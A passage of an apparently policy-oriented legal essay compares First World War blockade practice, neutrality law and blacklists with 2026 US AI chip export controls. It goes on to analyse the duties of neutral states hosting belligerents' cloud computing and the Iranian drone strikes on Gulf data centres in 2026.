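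Swedes had clearly not begun to eat ten times as much lard, so much of the total must have gone elsewhere. But the figure did not identify which shipments had, and an honest importer had to prove that his own lard had stayed in Sweden. Prize courts now accepted evidence from any source, and once a captor had shown reasonable suspicion, the owner had to prove that the goods were going to a neutral buyer. Tucker apparently found no case in which a court condemned goods on statistics alone, though statistics may have decided some cases. Holding goods in a British port kept them from Germany, so Britain hardly needed a final judgment.

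In a note of October 1915, the United States protested against the evidence Britain used, the legality of its blockade and the prize courts themselves. It argued that a belligerent's own courts were "inherently defective" as a remedy for a wrong between nations. Britain replied that its prize courts applied international law and could refuse to enforce government orders that conflicted with it. Polk (1916), in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1916*, gives a year-by-year account of such protests, prepared by a senior State Department official for a congressman who wanted to know what the department had done.

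Britain's answer was partly true. That same April its highest prize tribunal held, in the case of the ship *Zamora*, that government orders could not override international law. But the U.S. State Department's *Neutral rights*, an index of its correspondence for 1916, records later decisions that upheld the March 1915 order stopping nearly all trade with Germany. The courts were independent enough to disagree with the government on some points, but they left its trade restrictions in place.

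American diplomats got more from quiet bargaining over particular goods. The same index lists informal arrangements for importing dyes, drugs, sugar-beet seed and knitting needles from Germany. Britain also pointed out that American exports to Scandinavia and the Netherlands had risen to $274 million in the first nine months of 1915, from $127 million in the same months of 1913. That increase makes it hard to believe that British controls were destroying the trade, though it is little evidence of how individual shippers fared when their cargoes were held in British ports.

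### Certificates and blacklists

In March 1916, at the suggestion of Robert Skinner, the American consul general in London, Britain began to issue "letters of assurance", soon known by their telegraphic name, navicert. An exporter described a cargo to British officials before it sailed, and if they approved, the ship could expect to pass the blockade without delay. When Britain revived the system in 1939, the newspaper report *Neutral Shipping* described navicerts as "commercial passports". They were optional at first, but from the summer of 1940 Britain treated the lack of one as a reason to seize a cargo, so an American selling to a Spaniard effectively needed a British permit.

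The blacklist targeted firms instead of cargoes. An Act of December 1915 let the British government forbid its subjects to deal with named persons in neutral countries who had enemy ties. Dehne (2005), in *From “Business as Usual” to a More Global War*, traces the idea to British merchants in South America, who had been losing business to German rivals for years and saw the war as a chance to win it back. British shipowners and bankers opposed the blacklist, fearing that neutral competitors would take the customers they had to turn away. There was also a real security argument for it, since German firms were suspected of supplying German cruisers with coal.

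In July 1916 Britain added some 80 firms in the United States to its published blacklist. Skinner (1916), in *The Consul General at London (Skinner) to the Secretary of State*, reported that these firms were already on a much larger unpublished list. British officials presumed that goods were for the enemy if a firm on either list was involved. Skinner also reported that some firms of German origin had stayed off the published list by buying British and French war bonds.

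Washington protested within days against "arbitrary interference with neutral trade". The foreign secretary, Viscount Grey, replied that the ban applied only to British subjects and was plainly within Britain's rights, according to the newspaper report *Britain's Black List*. He had a point, because a state can usually forbid its own citizens to trade with someone, but British firms owned so much of the world's shipping, banking and coal supply that the ban also affected neutrals. Britain blacklisted one American company's steamship because it had carried goods for a listed firm, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Page)*. Another State Department telegram reported that American companies in China had to dismiss German employees before British ships and banks would serve them.

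The British ambassador assured Polk, the acting secretary of state, that firms would not be listed merely for trading with listed ones. *Memorandum, of the Acting Secretary of State* records Polk's reply that the company Morris was already avoiding a listed firm out of fear. The ambassador also promised that London would consider requests for removal, but the list remained. In September Congress authorised the president to retaliate against countries that discriminated against American trade, but Woodrow Wilson never used the power.

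### When the largest neutral joined the war

The United States entered the war in April 1917, and Britain took the American firms off its blacklist that month. *The United States and the Rights of Neutrals, 1917-1918* (Morrissey, 1937) reports that Polk joked at a meeting with British officials that it would take the Americans "only two months to become as great criminals as you are".

In June 1917 Congress authorised an embargo on exports, and by the end of August American officials were withholding licences for controlled goods bound for the northern European neutrals. In December the secretary of state, Lansing, sent out the first American list of enemy-linked firms, with some 1,600 names in Latin America. By May 1918 the list had grown to some 5,000 names across several continents and was practically identical to the British and French lists, according to the War Trade Board (1918), which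 was in charge of it. The board also compiled a confidential "cloak list" of cover names for British, French and Italian use, according to the U.S. State Department.

Morrissey argues that the joke hides a real difference between British and American methods. American officials still considered some British methods illegal and refused to take part in them. Britain seized other people's goods at sea, while the United States mostly refused to sell its own. The United States also declined to join a British warning to neutral banks, and in 1918 it tried to replace British navicerts for American exports with its own licences. American exporters still needed permission, but now from their own government.

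Refusing to sell proved at least as effective as seizing cargoes. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for 1917 records the northern neutrals' warning that a refusal to sell would drive them toward Germany. But they needed American grain, and several eventually agreed to limit their trade with Germany in return for supplies. In March 1918, after talks with the Dutch had stalled, the United States took over Dutch merchant ships in American ports. Most American sanctions today rest on emergency powers that descend from the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in October 1917.

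### The same devices in AI controls

The Commerce Control List resembles a contraband list, since both name goods in advance by their usefulness in war. Rules about particular users, such as the military-intelligence provision behind the June 2026 order, resemble conditional contraband. When Commerce extended that provision to every foreigner, it probably reasoned, much as Britain did in 1916, that officials who cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians must treat everyone as a soldier. Tucker's objection applies to both, since a few suspect users are not evidence about the rest. Britain could at least cite German rules on cotton, while Commerce published no evidence.

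American rules on chips that pass through third countries on the way to China resemble the doctrine of continuous voyage. The British also applied the doctrine to goods that changed form on the journey. In 1917 a prize court held that leather bound for Sweden, where a factory would turn it into boots for German soldiers, did not become innocent because of the work done there. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is broader, because it applies even though the chip never travels on and only the results of its calculations do. The prize court also had evidence that the boots were for an army, whereas BIS needs no evidence of what the Chinese-owned tenant does with the chips.

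Under its lard quotas, Britain compared a country's imports with its peacetime purchases and treated the surplus as evidence of smuggling. The AI Diffusion Rule's national quotas could not work this way, because demand for AI chips is new and growing everywhere, which leaves no normal level to compare against. A country that bought ten times as many processors in 2026 as in 2022 may simply have built its first large data centre. The American quotas instead capped how much computing power a country could have, whether or not anyone suspected it of passing chips on.

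Navicerts resemble the approvals that Washington gives to individual chip buyers in the Emirates, and to the trusted partners of 2026. Advance approval helps honest buyers because they learn whether a purchase is allowed before paying for it. But the history of the navicert is also a warning to them, because a certificate that speeds up some shipments makes every shipment without one look suspicious. In the Second World War, Britain took only months to make the optional certificate mandatory.

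The 1916 blacklist has the closest modern equivalent, the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Both lists frighten firms that are not on them. The American list has a clearer procedure for requesting removal but a wider legal reach. Grey could say that the British list bound only British subjects, whereas the foreign direct product rule lets the American list bind foreign factories too.

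### Where the comparison breaks

A state may search neutral ships and seize contraband only when it is at war. Britain, at war in 1915, could intercept lard that no British subject had produced, bought or carried. The United States and China are rivals at peace, so neither may stop a Malaysian freighter on the high seas to look for processors. The United States can control American chips through the companies that make and sell them, but it has no equivalent power over a Chinese chip on its way to Brazil.

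Traders also have fewer protections in peacetime. Under the old law, a neutral merchant had a right to trade in anything that was not contraband, and a belligerent that took his goods had to defend the seizure in court. A foreign company that cannot buy an H200 has lost no property and usually has no right to the sale. The June order is therefore closer to the American embargo of 1917 than to the British seizures of 1915. The neutrals facing that embargo got their grain by bargaining rather than by citing their rights. Dependent states with something to withhold, such as South Korea with its memory chips, are better placed to bargain than those that only buy.

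The other difference concerns remote services. When a hospital sends a question to a model abroad, no ship carries the answer, so a navy has nothing to search and a prize court has nothing to award. The provider can cut off access by closing an account, which is cheaper and faster than using a fleet and removes the step at which a captor had to bring the goods before a judge.

Wireless telegraphy is a closer parallel to shared compute than cargo is. While neutral in the First World War, the United States censored coded wireless messages sent from its territory, because a warship at sea could receive them and American soil might become a base for naval operations. It left undersea cables open. Polk explained that a cable could not reach a warship directly, and that a belligerent who objected to one could cut it. If a foreign army uses a data centre in a neutral state, that state must decide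 whether the data centre is more like a wireless station or a cable. The question falls under the law on what neutrals may allow on their own territory. Under that law, Britain had paid the United States $15.5 million for letting the Confederate raider *Alabama* leave a British shipyard.

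## What a neutral state may and must do when it hosts a belligerent's computing

A shipyard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The American minister in London gave the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but officials took so long to consider it that the *Alabama* left in July 1862, supposedly on a trial run. It took on guns near the Azores and then captured more than 60 Union merchant ships.

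In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to send the dispute to arbitration under rules they set themselves. The rules required a neutral to use "due diligence" to stop anyone fitting out a warship on its territory if it had reasonable ground to believe the ship would be used against a state with which it was at peace. In September 1872 the arbitrators, meeting in Geneva, held Britain liable for the *Alabama*. They decided that the greater the danger to a belligerent if a neutral failed in its duty, the more care the neutral must take. They also rejected Britain's argument that its own statutes had given officials too little power to act. By that reasoning, a state that hosts data centres could not excuse itself by saying it had never passed a law to inspect them.

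Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) requires a neutral only to use "the means at its disposal", because the governments negotiating it found the arbitrators' standard too demanding. A poor state may therefore do less than a rich one.

### The rules of 1907

The rules for land, where data centres stand, are in the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), signed at The Hague on the same day. Seven of its articles bear on computing:

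- **Article 1** makes the territory of neutral states inviolable.
- **Article 2** forbids belligerents to move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across it.
- **Article 3** forbids belligerents to build a wireless station "or other apparatus" there for communicating with their forces. They also may not use a station they set up before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to public messages.
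- **Article 5** forbids the neutral to allow any of this on its territory.
- **Article 7** says that a neutral need not stop the export of arms, or of anything else an army can use, to either side.
- **Article 8** says that it need not restrict belligerents' use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether these belong to the state, to companies or to individuals.
- **Article 9** says that if a neutral does restrict the things covered by articles 7 and 8, it must apply the restriction impartially to both belligerents. It must also make the private owners of cables and wireless equipment observe the same duty.

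Article 3 was a response to Russia's conduct in its recent war with Japan. In 1904, Russia kept in touch with its besieged garrison at Port Arthur through a wireless station at Chefoo, in neutral China.

Article 7 covers private trade only. The naval convention forbids a neutral government to supply a belligerent with war material of any kind. Article 9 requires private cable companies to treat both sides impartially but does not mention arms makers, so a private arms maker in a neutral country may sell to one side and refuse the other. A neutral state may leave alone the computing it hosts whether that computing resembles arms (article 7) or the telegraph (article 8), but the company that runs the data centre may pick a side only if the computing resembles arms.

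Impartial treatment means the same rule for both sides, even if it hurts one of them more. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021), an ETH Zurich study, gives the example of the American ban on coded wireless messages in 1914. Britain had just cut Germany's only transatlantic cable, so Germany needed wireless far more than Britain did, but the ban still complied with article 9. Neutrals have also avoided trouble by closing a service to everybody. Switzerland suspended almost all international telephone traffic during the First World War, and calls fell by more than 99 per cent. A country whose banks and hospitals run on foreign cloud services could hardly do the same today.

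The convention applies only if every belligerent has joined it, but states treat its main rules as customary law, which binds them anyway. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that neutrality applies in all international armed conflicts, whatever weapons the parties use. Lawyers disagree about whether it applies as soon as fighting starts or only once a conflict reaches a significant scale. Neutrality law does not cover civil wars or peacetime hacking and sabotage between rival states. It may therefore not cover the recordings that Israel's Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, because governments dispute whether the war in Gaza is a conflict between states.

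### Rules for computer networks

No treaty has updated these rules for computers. The best-known attempt is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. Under its neutrality rules, belligerents may not exercise "belligerent rights" by cyber means against neutral infrastructure (rule 150) or in neutral territory (rule 151). A neutral state may not knowingly allow them to do so from infrastructure on its territory or under its exclusive control (rule 152). If it fails to stop them, the opposing belligerent may take the steps necessary to counter the operation (rule 153). No state may use neutrality to justify defying binding measures of the UN Security Council (rule 154).

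Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German scholar of the law of war whom Cordey and Kohler cite, defines belligerent rights as every measure that the law of war allows against an enemy, including capture and interception as well as attacks. Under the manual's definition of neutral infrastructure, a data centre in a neutral country is neutral even if a belligerent's citizens own it.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes itself as only the opinion of its experts. *Non-Participation in Armed Conflict*, a book on neutrality, calls it "soft law" and says that the few states with military manuals on cyber warfare do not generally follow it. In 2021 Cordey and Kohler found only six states that had published views on neutrality in cyberspace. CCDCOE's collection *Neutrality* now also includes Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic.

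The longest dispute is over attacks that only pass through a neutral country's network. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that article 2, the ban on munitions convoys, covers a cyber weapon sent through neutral cables, but that the neutral must act only if it knows about the transmission and can stop it. The United States disagrees, and its military's Law of War Manual applies article 8 even to data that works as a weapon, as long as the data travels over a network open to the public and destroys nothing in the neutral country. France also disagrees, arguing that the law prohibits only the physical transit of troops and convoys. Denmark is stricter and assumes that belligerents may not use neutral infrastructure for acts of war at all.

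The American view suits a country that may want to send such attacks itself, but there is a good practical argument for it. The internet breaks a message into packets that can take different routes, so a neutral would have to inspect everybody's traffic to recognise an attack, and might still miss it.

That argument is much weaker for a data centre, which stays in one place and has a known operator. France is lenient about cables, but it says a neutral must prevent any belligerent use of digital infrastructure on its territory, except the use of networks for communication. The Czech Republic takes a similar position, with an exception for publicly accessible networks such as the internet. Switzerland specifically requires a neutral to keep belligerents out of its own military systems, and otherwise bars belligerents from conducting cyber operations from neutral territory. Under the Oslo Manual,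 a 2020 restatement by another group of experts, merely using neutral infrastructure is not generally prohibited, but launching attacks from it is. If an army keeps its payroll on rented servers in a neutral country, a literal reading of the French position requires the neutral to stop it, but the Oslo rules do not.

States also disagree about how closely a neutral state must monitor cyber activity. The Netherlands has said that protecting its neutrality takes "constant vigilance" and a permanent scanning capability. Austria rejects permanent monitoring as a threat to human rights, but accepts a duty to stop military cyber activities that it knew about or should have known about. Cloud computing makes a neutral state less likely to know about them. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that cloud companies spread their customers' work across borders,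 so part of an army's computing may run in neutral states. The company often cannot see what its customers are doing, and the host government usually knows even less.

The Tallinn experts sensibly consider that a neutral knows about an operation once the injured side has credibly informed it, much as the American minister informed Britain in 1862. A government whose officials receive good evidence and fail to act on it would be in Britain's position.

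### Whether a data centre is like a telegraph

The case for applying article 8 to computing rests on a comparison with the telegraph, which in 1907 was the most advanced means of sending information and a service that anyone could buy. Cloud companies also sell to the public on standard terms, and an army that rents storage and email from them is a customer like any other. The reason for the old rule also still holds in part. Neutrals could not screen belligerents' messages without censoring everyone's, and checking what every cloud customer computes today would mean spying on all of them.

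The case against starts with the article's text, which lists only communications equipment. Colonel Borel, who explained the article to the 1907 conference, said it concerned equipment whose operation "for the transmission of news, has the character of a public service". A telegraph delivers the message the sender wrote, whereas an army that sends drone footage to an AI model gets back new information, such as the positions of enemy guns. In 1999 the US Defense Department's lawyers drew this distinction for satellites. They thought that relaying a belligerent's messages was compatible with neutrality if the service was open to both sides, but that supplying the belligerent with images, weather data or navigation could entitle its enemy to act in self-defence.

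AI companies also have trouble showing that they serve the public, since some turn away customers from certain countries and reserve certain models for selected partners. A telegraph office that accepted messages only from approved customers would not have been a public service, so article 8 fits a provider less well with each access rule it adds.

It is better to consider each use separately. Article 8 fits an army's stored files and messages, but it is a rule about carrying information, so it would be a stretch to apply it to the production of military results. A neutral would not have to shut an army out of a use that falls outside article 8. The Swiss delegation noted in 1907 that articles 6 to 9 were clarifications, and that nobody should infer a ban from what they leave out. A private company's computing service could still come under article 7 as something "of use to an army". The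 neutral would have to intervene only if the belligerent was using neutral territory in a way that articles 2 to 5 forbid.

### Rented cloud, live targeting and dedicated facilities

Suppose an army keeps its maintenance records and staff email on ordinary cloud servers in a neutral country, on the same terms as any other customer. On most readings, the neutral state may allow this and has no reason to investigate. It may also forbid such use, if it does so for both sides. The same account could run a targeting program the next day without any visible change at the data center, so the neutral state's duty to act begins only when it learns of the new use.

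The case is different when a belligerent's officers use a model running in the neutral country for live targeting. They send it drone footage, it returns a ranked list of coordinates, and their artillery fires a few minutes later. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare by a Harvard research programme says that belligerents may not use neutral territory as a base "for attack, targeting, or intelligence purposes". Draft rules on air warfare from 1923 would have required neutrals to prevent aerial observation of one side on behalf of the other. Neither text is binding. A defender of the army could also reply that the officers and the guns are elsewhere and that the company is only selling a service.

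The comparison with shell exports does not work well for a model that runs in a neutral country and takes part in every strike. Closing a shell factory does not stop the army from firing the shells it has already received. Switching off the model would stop the next strike, or at least slow it down, which makes the data centre look more like part of the army's operations than like a supplier. If the company instead trained the model in the neutral country and the army took the weights home, the comparison would hold, and article 7 would allow the sale. Whether neutrality is breached would therefore depend on where the model runs, an odd result that follows from a law based on territory.

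A facility built for one belligerent is the easiest case to judge. If an army builds a data centre in a neutral country during a war and sends the results to its troops, the data centre is probably an "apparatus for the purpose of communicating with belligerent forces", and the neutral must stop it. The data centre's work is computing, but it is of no use to an army that cannot receive the results. An army may keep using a data centre it built before the war only if the facility is open to the public or also has a non-military purpose.

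Many modern arrangements fall between these descriptions. Cloud companies build separate "regions" for governments, which ordinary customers cannot rent. A company that reserves one for a foreign defence ministry is not itself a belligerent, so article 3 does not quite apply to it, but the reason for the article still applies. A good test is who else may rent the machines, which the host can check without reading anybody's data.

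Who owns the machines also matters. Article 8 lets a neutral government carry belligerents' messages on its own cables, but no rule lets it supply them with war material. Jeremy Davis, whose work on neutrality and defence treaties Lawfare cites, interprets the duty not to participate as ruling out "logistics services" as well as weapons. A government that owns a supercomputer, or a large share of the company that runs it, cannot easily describe an army's use of the machine as private trade. Julius Stone, an Australian international lawyer, warned in 1954 that the growth of state trading had undermined the distinction between public and private suppliers.

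### The invented case: H, P and two armies

In the invented case, states R and S are at war, and both rent computing capacity in H from a company based in P. R wants S cut off. H and P are both neutral.

If H bars R's army from renting ordinary cloud capacity, article 9 requires it to bar S's army too. Italy and the Netherlands have both explicitly said that this rule applies to digital infrastructure. H does not have to make the two sides' losses equal, so the ban would be impartial even if R had rented ten times as many servers as S and lost far more. H could also choose a narrower rule, such as a ban on targeting, as long as it bound both armies. R has little reason to press its demand, because H could exclude S's army only by excluding R's as well.

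The answer changes if H acted because R was running live targeting from the data centre. H would then be stopping a breach of its neutrality, as article 5 requires, and could leave S's access in place until S did the same. H would need evidence and would have to judge S by the same standard. If H had promised by treaty to keep the service open to all, the *Wimbledon* judgment of 1923, about the Kiel Canal, suggests that neutrality would not excuse it from keeping that promise.

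Switzerland had to make such decisions in March 2026, when its government stopped approving new arms exports to the United States for the duration of the war with Iran, according to Le News' *Switzerland halts new arms exports to America* (2026). Existing licences stayed valid, and an expert group began to review goods with both civilian and military uses. LB.ua's *Швейцарія заблокувала експорт зброї до США через війну з Іраном* (2026) adds that Switzerland had issued no final arms licences for Israel or Iran for years. No belligerent could therefore get a new licence, although only the United States still had existing ones to use.

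Switzerland refused two American requests to cross its airspace in connection with the war in Iran and approved three others, according to Mediafax's *Elveția suspendă exporturile de armament către SUA din cauza războiului din Iran*. A host could also decide requests for computing one at a time, though it would learn less about their purpose from a cloud account than from a flight plan.

Reto Nause, a Centre party politician, warned that impartiality could harm Switzerland, because countries denied its exports might hold back Patriot missile defences or spare parts for fighter jets. By early December, Swiss voters had approved looser rules on arms sales. The change should help Swiss companies profit from Europe's higher defence spending, according to The Irish Times' *A little less neutral* (2026).

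Now suppose that H does nothing, and the company bars R because P has ordered it to. If the data centre counts as a supplier under article 7, the company may choose its customers, and H has imposed no restriction that it must apply equally. R's complaint is against P. If P is neutral, its order restricts the export of services, so it should order the company to bar S's army too. P would owe R no impartiality if it were at war with R.

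If the data centre counts as a telegraph under article 8, H must make the company treat both armies alike. H could order the company to restore R's access, but the company would then be disobeying P, and H cannot run the service without it. H can enforce equal treatment by itself only by cutting off S's army too. The duty would then leave both armies without the service, although P wanted to exclude only R's and H wanted to exclude neither.

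Cordey and Kohler go further and treat unequal trade by companies in general as a breach of impartiality. Article 9 does not support this, because it extends the duty only to private owners of cables and wireless equipment. Their example from the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia is stronger. Tulip Systems, an American web-hosting company with a Georgian-born founder, offered to host the Georgian foreign ministry's website, and attackers then flooded its servers with traffic. If hosting a website resembles running a telegraph, the United States might have had to ensure that Tulip would host Russian sites too. The incident did not settle whether the United States had this duty, or whether the duty would have applied only if Russia had asked for hosting.

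State T, whose hospitals use the same service, has no claim under any of these rules. The impartiality duty protects belligerents from each other, so an order excluding every foreigner, like the American order of June 2026, would satisfy it even though it would do T the most harm.

If H breaches its duties, the state whose army is harmed may protest, demand compensation or take proportionate countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make H comply. Force is the most disputed remedy. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval war, allows it only against a serious and immediate threat, when no feasible alternative is available in time, and only as far as strictly necessary. Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026 raised the question of whether a belligerent may ever bomb a server.

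### Whether a host may favour the victim

Strict impartiality requires H to treat an invader and the country it has invaded alike. Many lawyers and governments instead hold that a state may stay out of the fighting but discriminate in favour of the victim, a position known as qualified neutrality. The United States relied on it in 1941, when it was arming Britain but had not yet entered the war. Attorney General Robert Jackson argued that the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states had renounced war as an instrument of policy, had ended the duty to treat both sides alike.

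The argument for letting neutral states favour a victim of aggression became stronger in 1945, when the UN Charter prohibited the use of force and allowed states to help a victim defend itself. It would be strange for the law to forbid an invasion and also forbid neutrals from favouring its victim. State practice supports the argument too. In March 2022, 141 states in the UN General Assembly voted to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine, and dozens of countries that were not fighting sent Ukraine weapons.

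In 2022 Ukraine moved government records to cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, while Amazon and Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia. If article 9 applied strictly to cloud companies, the host countries would have had to make them either offer Russia the same service or stop hosting Ukraine's records.

The main objection to qualified neutrality is that somebody has to decide who the aggressor is. Cordey and Kohler quote Heintschel von Heinegg and the British military lawyer William Boothby, who think that it matters in practice only when the Security Council has identified the aggressor in a binding decision. In the Falklands war of 1982 and the Iran–Iraq war, both sides claimed to be defending themselves. If every state decides for itself, P and H may disagree, and the company in the invented case could receive one order to exclude R and another to exclude S. Smaller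 hosts also face a greater risk because the side they exclude may see them as enemies. The traditional duty at least gives them a reason to refuse both sides.

Nobody disputes that, under the UN Charter, a binding Security Council decision overrides the neutrality conventions. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council ordered all states to stop nearly all trade with Iraq, and a neutral could not lawfully have cited impartiality to keep supplying it. A similar order against R would oblige H to cut R off but leave H free to serve S. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council will not name one of them as an aggressor. Requiring the Council's approval therefore protects the most powerful belligerents best, which is the strongest reason for letting states judge for themselves in clear cases. A vote like that of 2022 does not bind anyone, but it is better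 evidence than one government's opinion.

Neutral states can also apply different rules to different goods. In 2022 Switzerland adopted the European Union's economic sanctions against Russia but refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. It treated ordinary trade as a policy choice and arms as subject to neutrality law. Under that approach, H could close its cloud to R's banks and oil companies while still serving S's, but would have to treat the two armies alike. Austria's constitution goes further and relaxes the country's neutrality whenever it acts within the EU's common foreign policy.

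Some hosts' neutrality is in question even apart from their data centres. The Gulf monarchies said they were neutral in the war on Iran, but they host major American bases, including Al Udeid in Qatar and Al Dhafra in the Emirates. Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026) concludes that a state with a belligerent's bases on its territory cannot in practice meet the duties of formal neutrality. In Dawn's *Legal vs political neutrality* (2026), a former law minister of Pakistan distinguishes the Gulf states' political neutrality from their legal status, which depends on the text of their defence pacts.

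Lottaz goes further in *Gulf Limbo*, arguing that hosting bases from which the United States launches strikes makes a state a co-belligerent. His example, Panama in the Second World War, is imperfect because Panama also declared war. A state that breaks its neutral duties exposes itself to countermeasures but does not automatically become a party to the war, and few governments would accept that it does.

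Qualified neutrality would not easily help the Gulf states either, since the United States and Israel struck first and also claimed self-defence. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Amazon's cloud infrastructure for Gulf banks was also processing American targeting data, and that Gulf governments had no meaningful say in this. But UNIDIR found no public information on whether the data centres that Iran struck served military operations. If CSIS is right, the Gulf governments were hosting live targeting they had not agreed to, and Iran could have given them notice, with evidence, before it attacked.

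A host can deal with part of this problem in advance. When Switzerland joined a French military satellite project, it kept its share of the costs small and obtained a clause that lets it suspend its participation if a war threatens its neutrality. A government negotiating over a new data centre could ask for a similar right to suspend military use by all belligerents, and could ask the company to keep armies' work separate from that of hospitals and banks. The government would have the most bargaining power before construction starts, while the company still needs the country's land and electricity.

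## Denying access by force: the strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

A host state can suspend an army's use of a data centre if it has negotiated the right. The army's enemy, with no contract to invoke and no authority over the company, can still bomb the building, cutting off all its users. Iran did this in March 2026, in what UNIDIR calls the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

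### What Iran hit and what stopped working

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles against neighbouring states. On the afternoon of 1 March, a strike set fire to a data centre in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to AWS's public event log, firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators. A second Emirati site lost power the next morning. AWS then confirmed that drones had "directly struck" both sites and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Some accounts put the first strike before dawn, apparently because the log uses US Pacific time.

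The second failure did much more harm than the first. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate zones within 100 kilometres of each other. AWS's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working on 1 March. Once the second zone failed, customers often could not store or retrieve files.

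The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that the strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, lists some of the affected businesses. Emirates NBD and the Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had intermittent failures in mobile and phone banking, and two payment firms, Alaan and Hubpay, reported disruption. Careem, the region's main taxi and delivery app, was fully working again after 48 hours.

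AP called the disruption "localized and limited", which is fair compared with the software faults that have taken AWS customers offline worldwide, but the damage lasted much longer. On 30 April AWS said its Emirati region could not reliably support customers' applications and that repairs would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the three Emirati zones. It had also lost data held only in Bahrain, where the damage covered several zones and exceeded what its systems could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

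By then, most customers had restored their operations elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that the Emirates, which usually has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, let some organisations move theirs abroad. The rules were meant to keep data under national control, but they had also left it within range of Iranian drones.

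Iran continued to attack. NDTV, citing the Financial Times, reported another drone strike on Amazon in Bahrain on 1 April. The next day the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that had claimed the March strikes, said it had hit Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The IRGC later claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation of that claim on Amazon's dashboard.

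Less is known about the strikes on Iran. US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, one of them linked to the IRGC, according to civil society reports cited by SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group. Later strikes are better documented. On 11 March a missile destroyed the digital security centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes* reported that a strike on the night of 5 April hit Sharif University of Technology's data centre, which supports Iran's AI platform and thousands of other digital services.

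### What each side said it was doing

Iranian state television said that the IRGC attacked Amazon "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers at Mayer Brown, reports that Iran also argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because the IRGC would not have needed to attack the centres to identify their role if it already knew what they were used for.

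RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to disrupt daily life, and perhaps to see whether any military system failed. Iran could have had all of these aims whether or not any military was using the servers.

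No public evidence shows that any of the data centres hit was doing American military work, although CSIS has reported American targeting work on Amazon's Gulf servers. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by the lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, gives a reason to doubt that report. The Pentagon requires cloud contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own premises, unless an official authorises an exception. The rule covers storage, however, and an army that wants fast answers from an AI model has good reason to run it close to the fighting, so CSIS could still be right.

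Israel said it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, which it accused of serving the army and the IRGC, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). In that statement, Israel referred to universities in general and did not explain what the Sharif data centre was doing. Bank Sepah was processing military salaries when the missile hit, according to a report that The Jerusalem Post relayed. Iran's foreign minister described the target as a bank branch "full of employees".

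### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Under the accepted definition, from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a military objective must make an "effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but the main rules on targeting bind them as customary law.

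A data centre easily meets the first condition if an army uses it to process intelligence, plan operations or run AI for targeting. Just Security contrasts such a data centre with one that only stores personnel records of civilian park rangers. A contract with the military is not enough to meet the condition. Amazon's cloud agreement with the Pentagon shows that some Amazon buildings serve the American military, but the attacker needs to know whether the building it intends to hit is one of them.

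Amazon's $11 billion data centre in Indiana helped to build Claude, which American forces reportedly used to speed up strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a Harvard law professor interviewed by The Intercept (2026), thinks that having trained the model would not be enough to make the site a target, but that it could become one if somebody were using it now to adjust the model for military operations.

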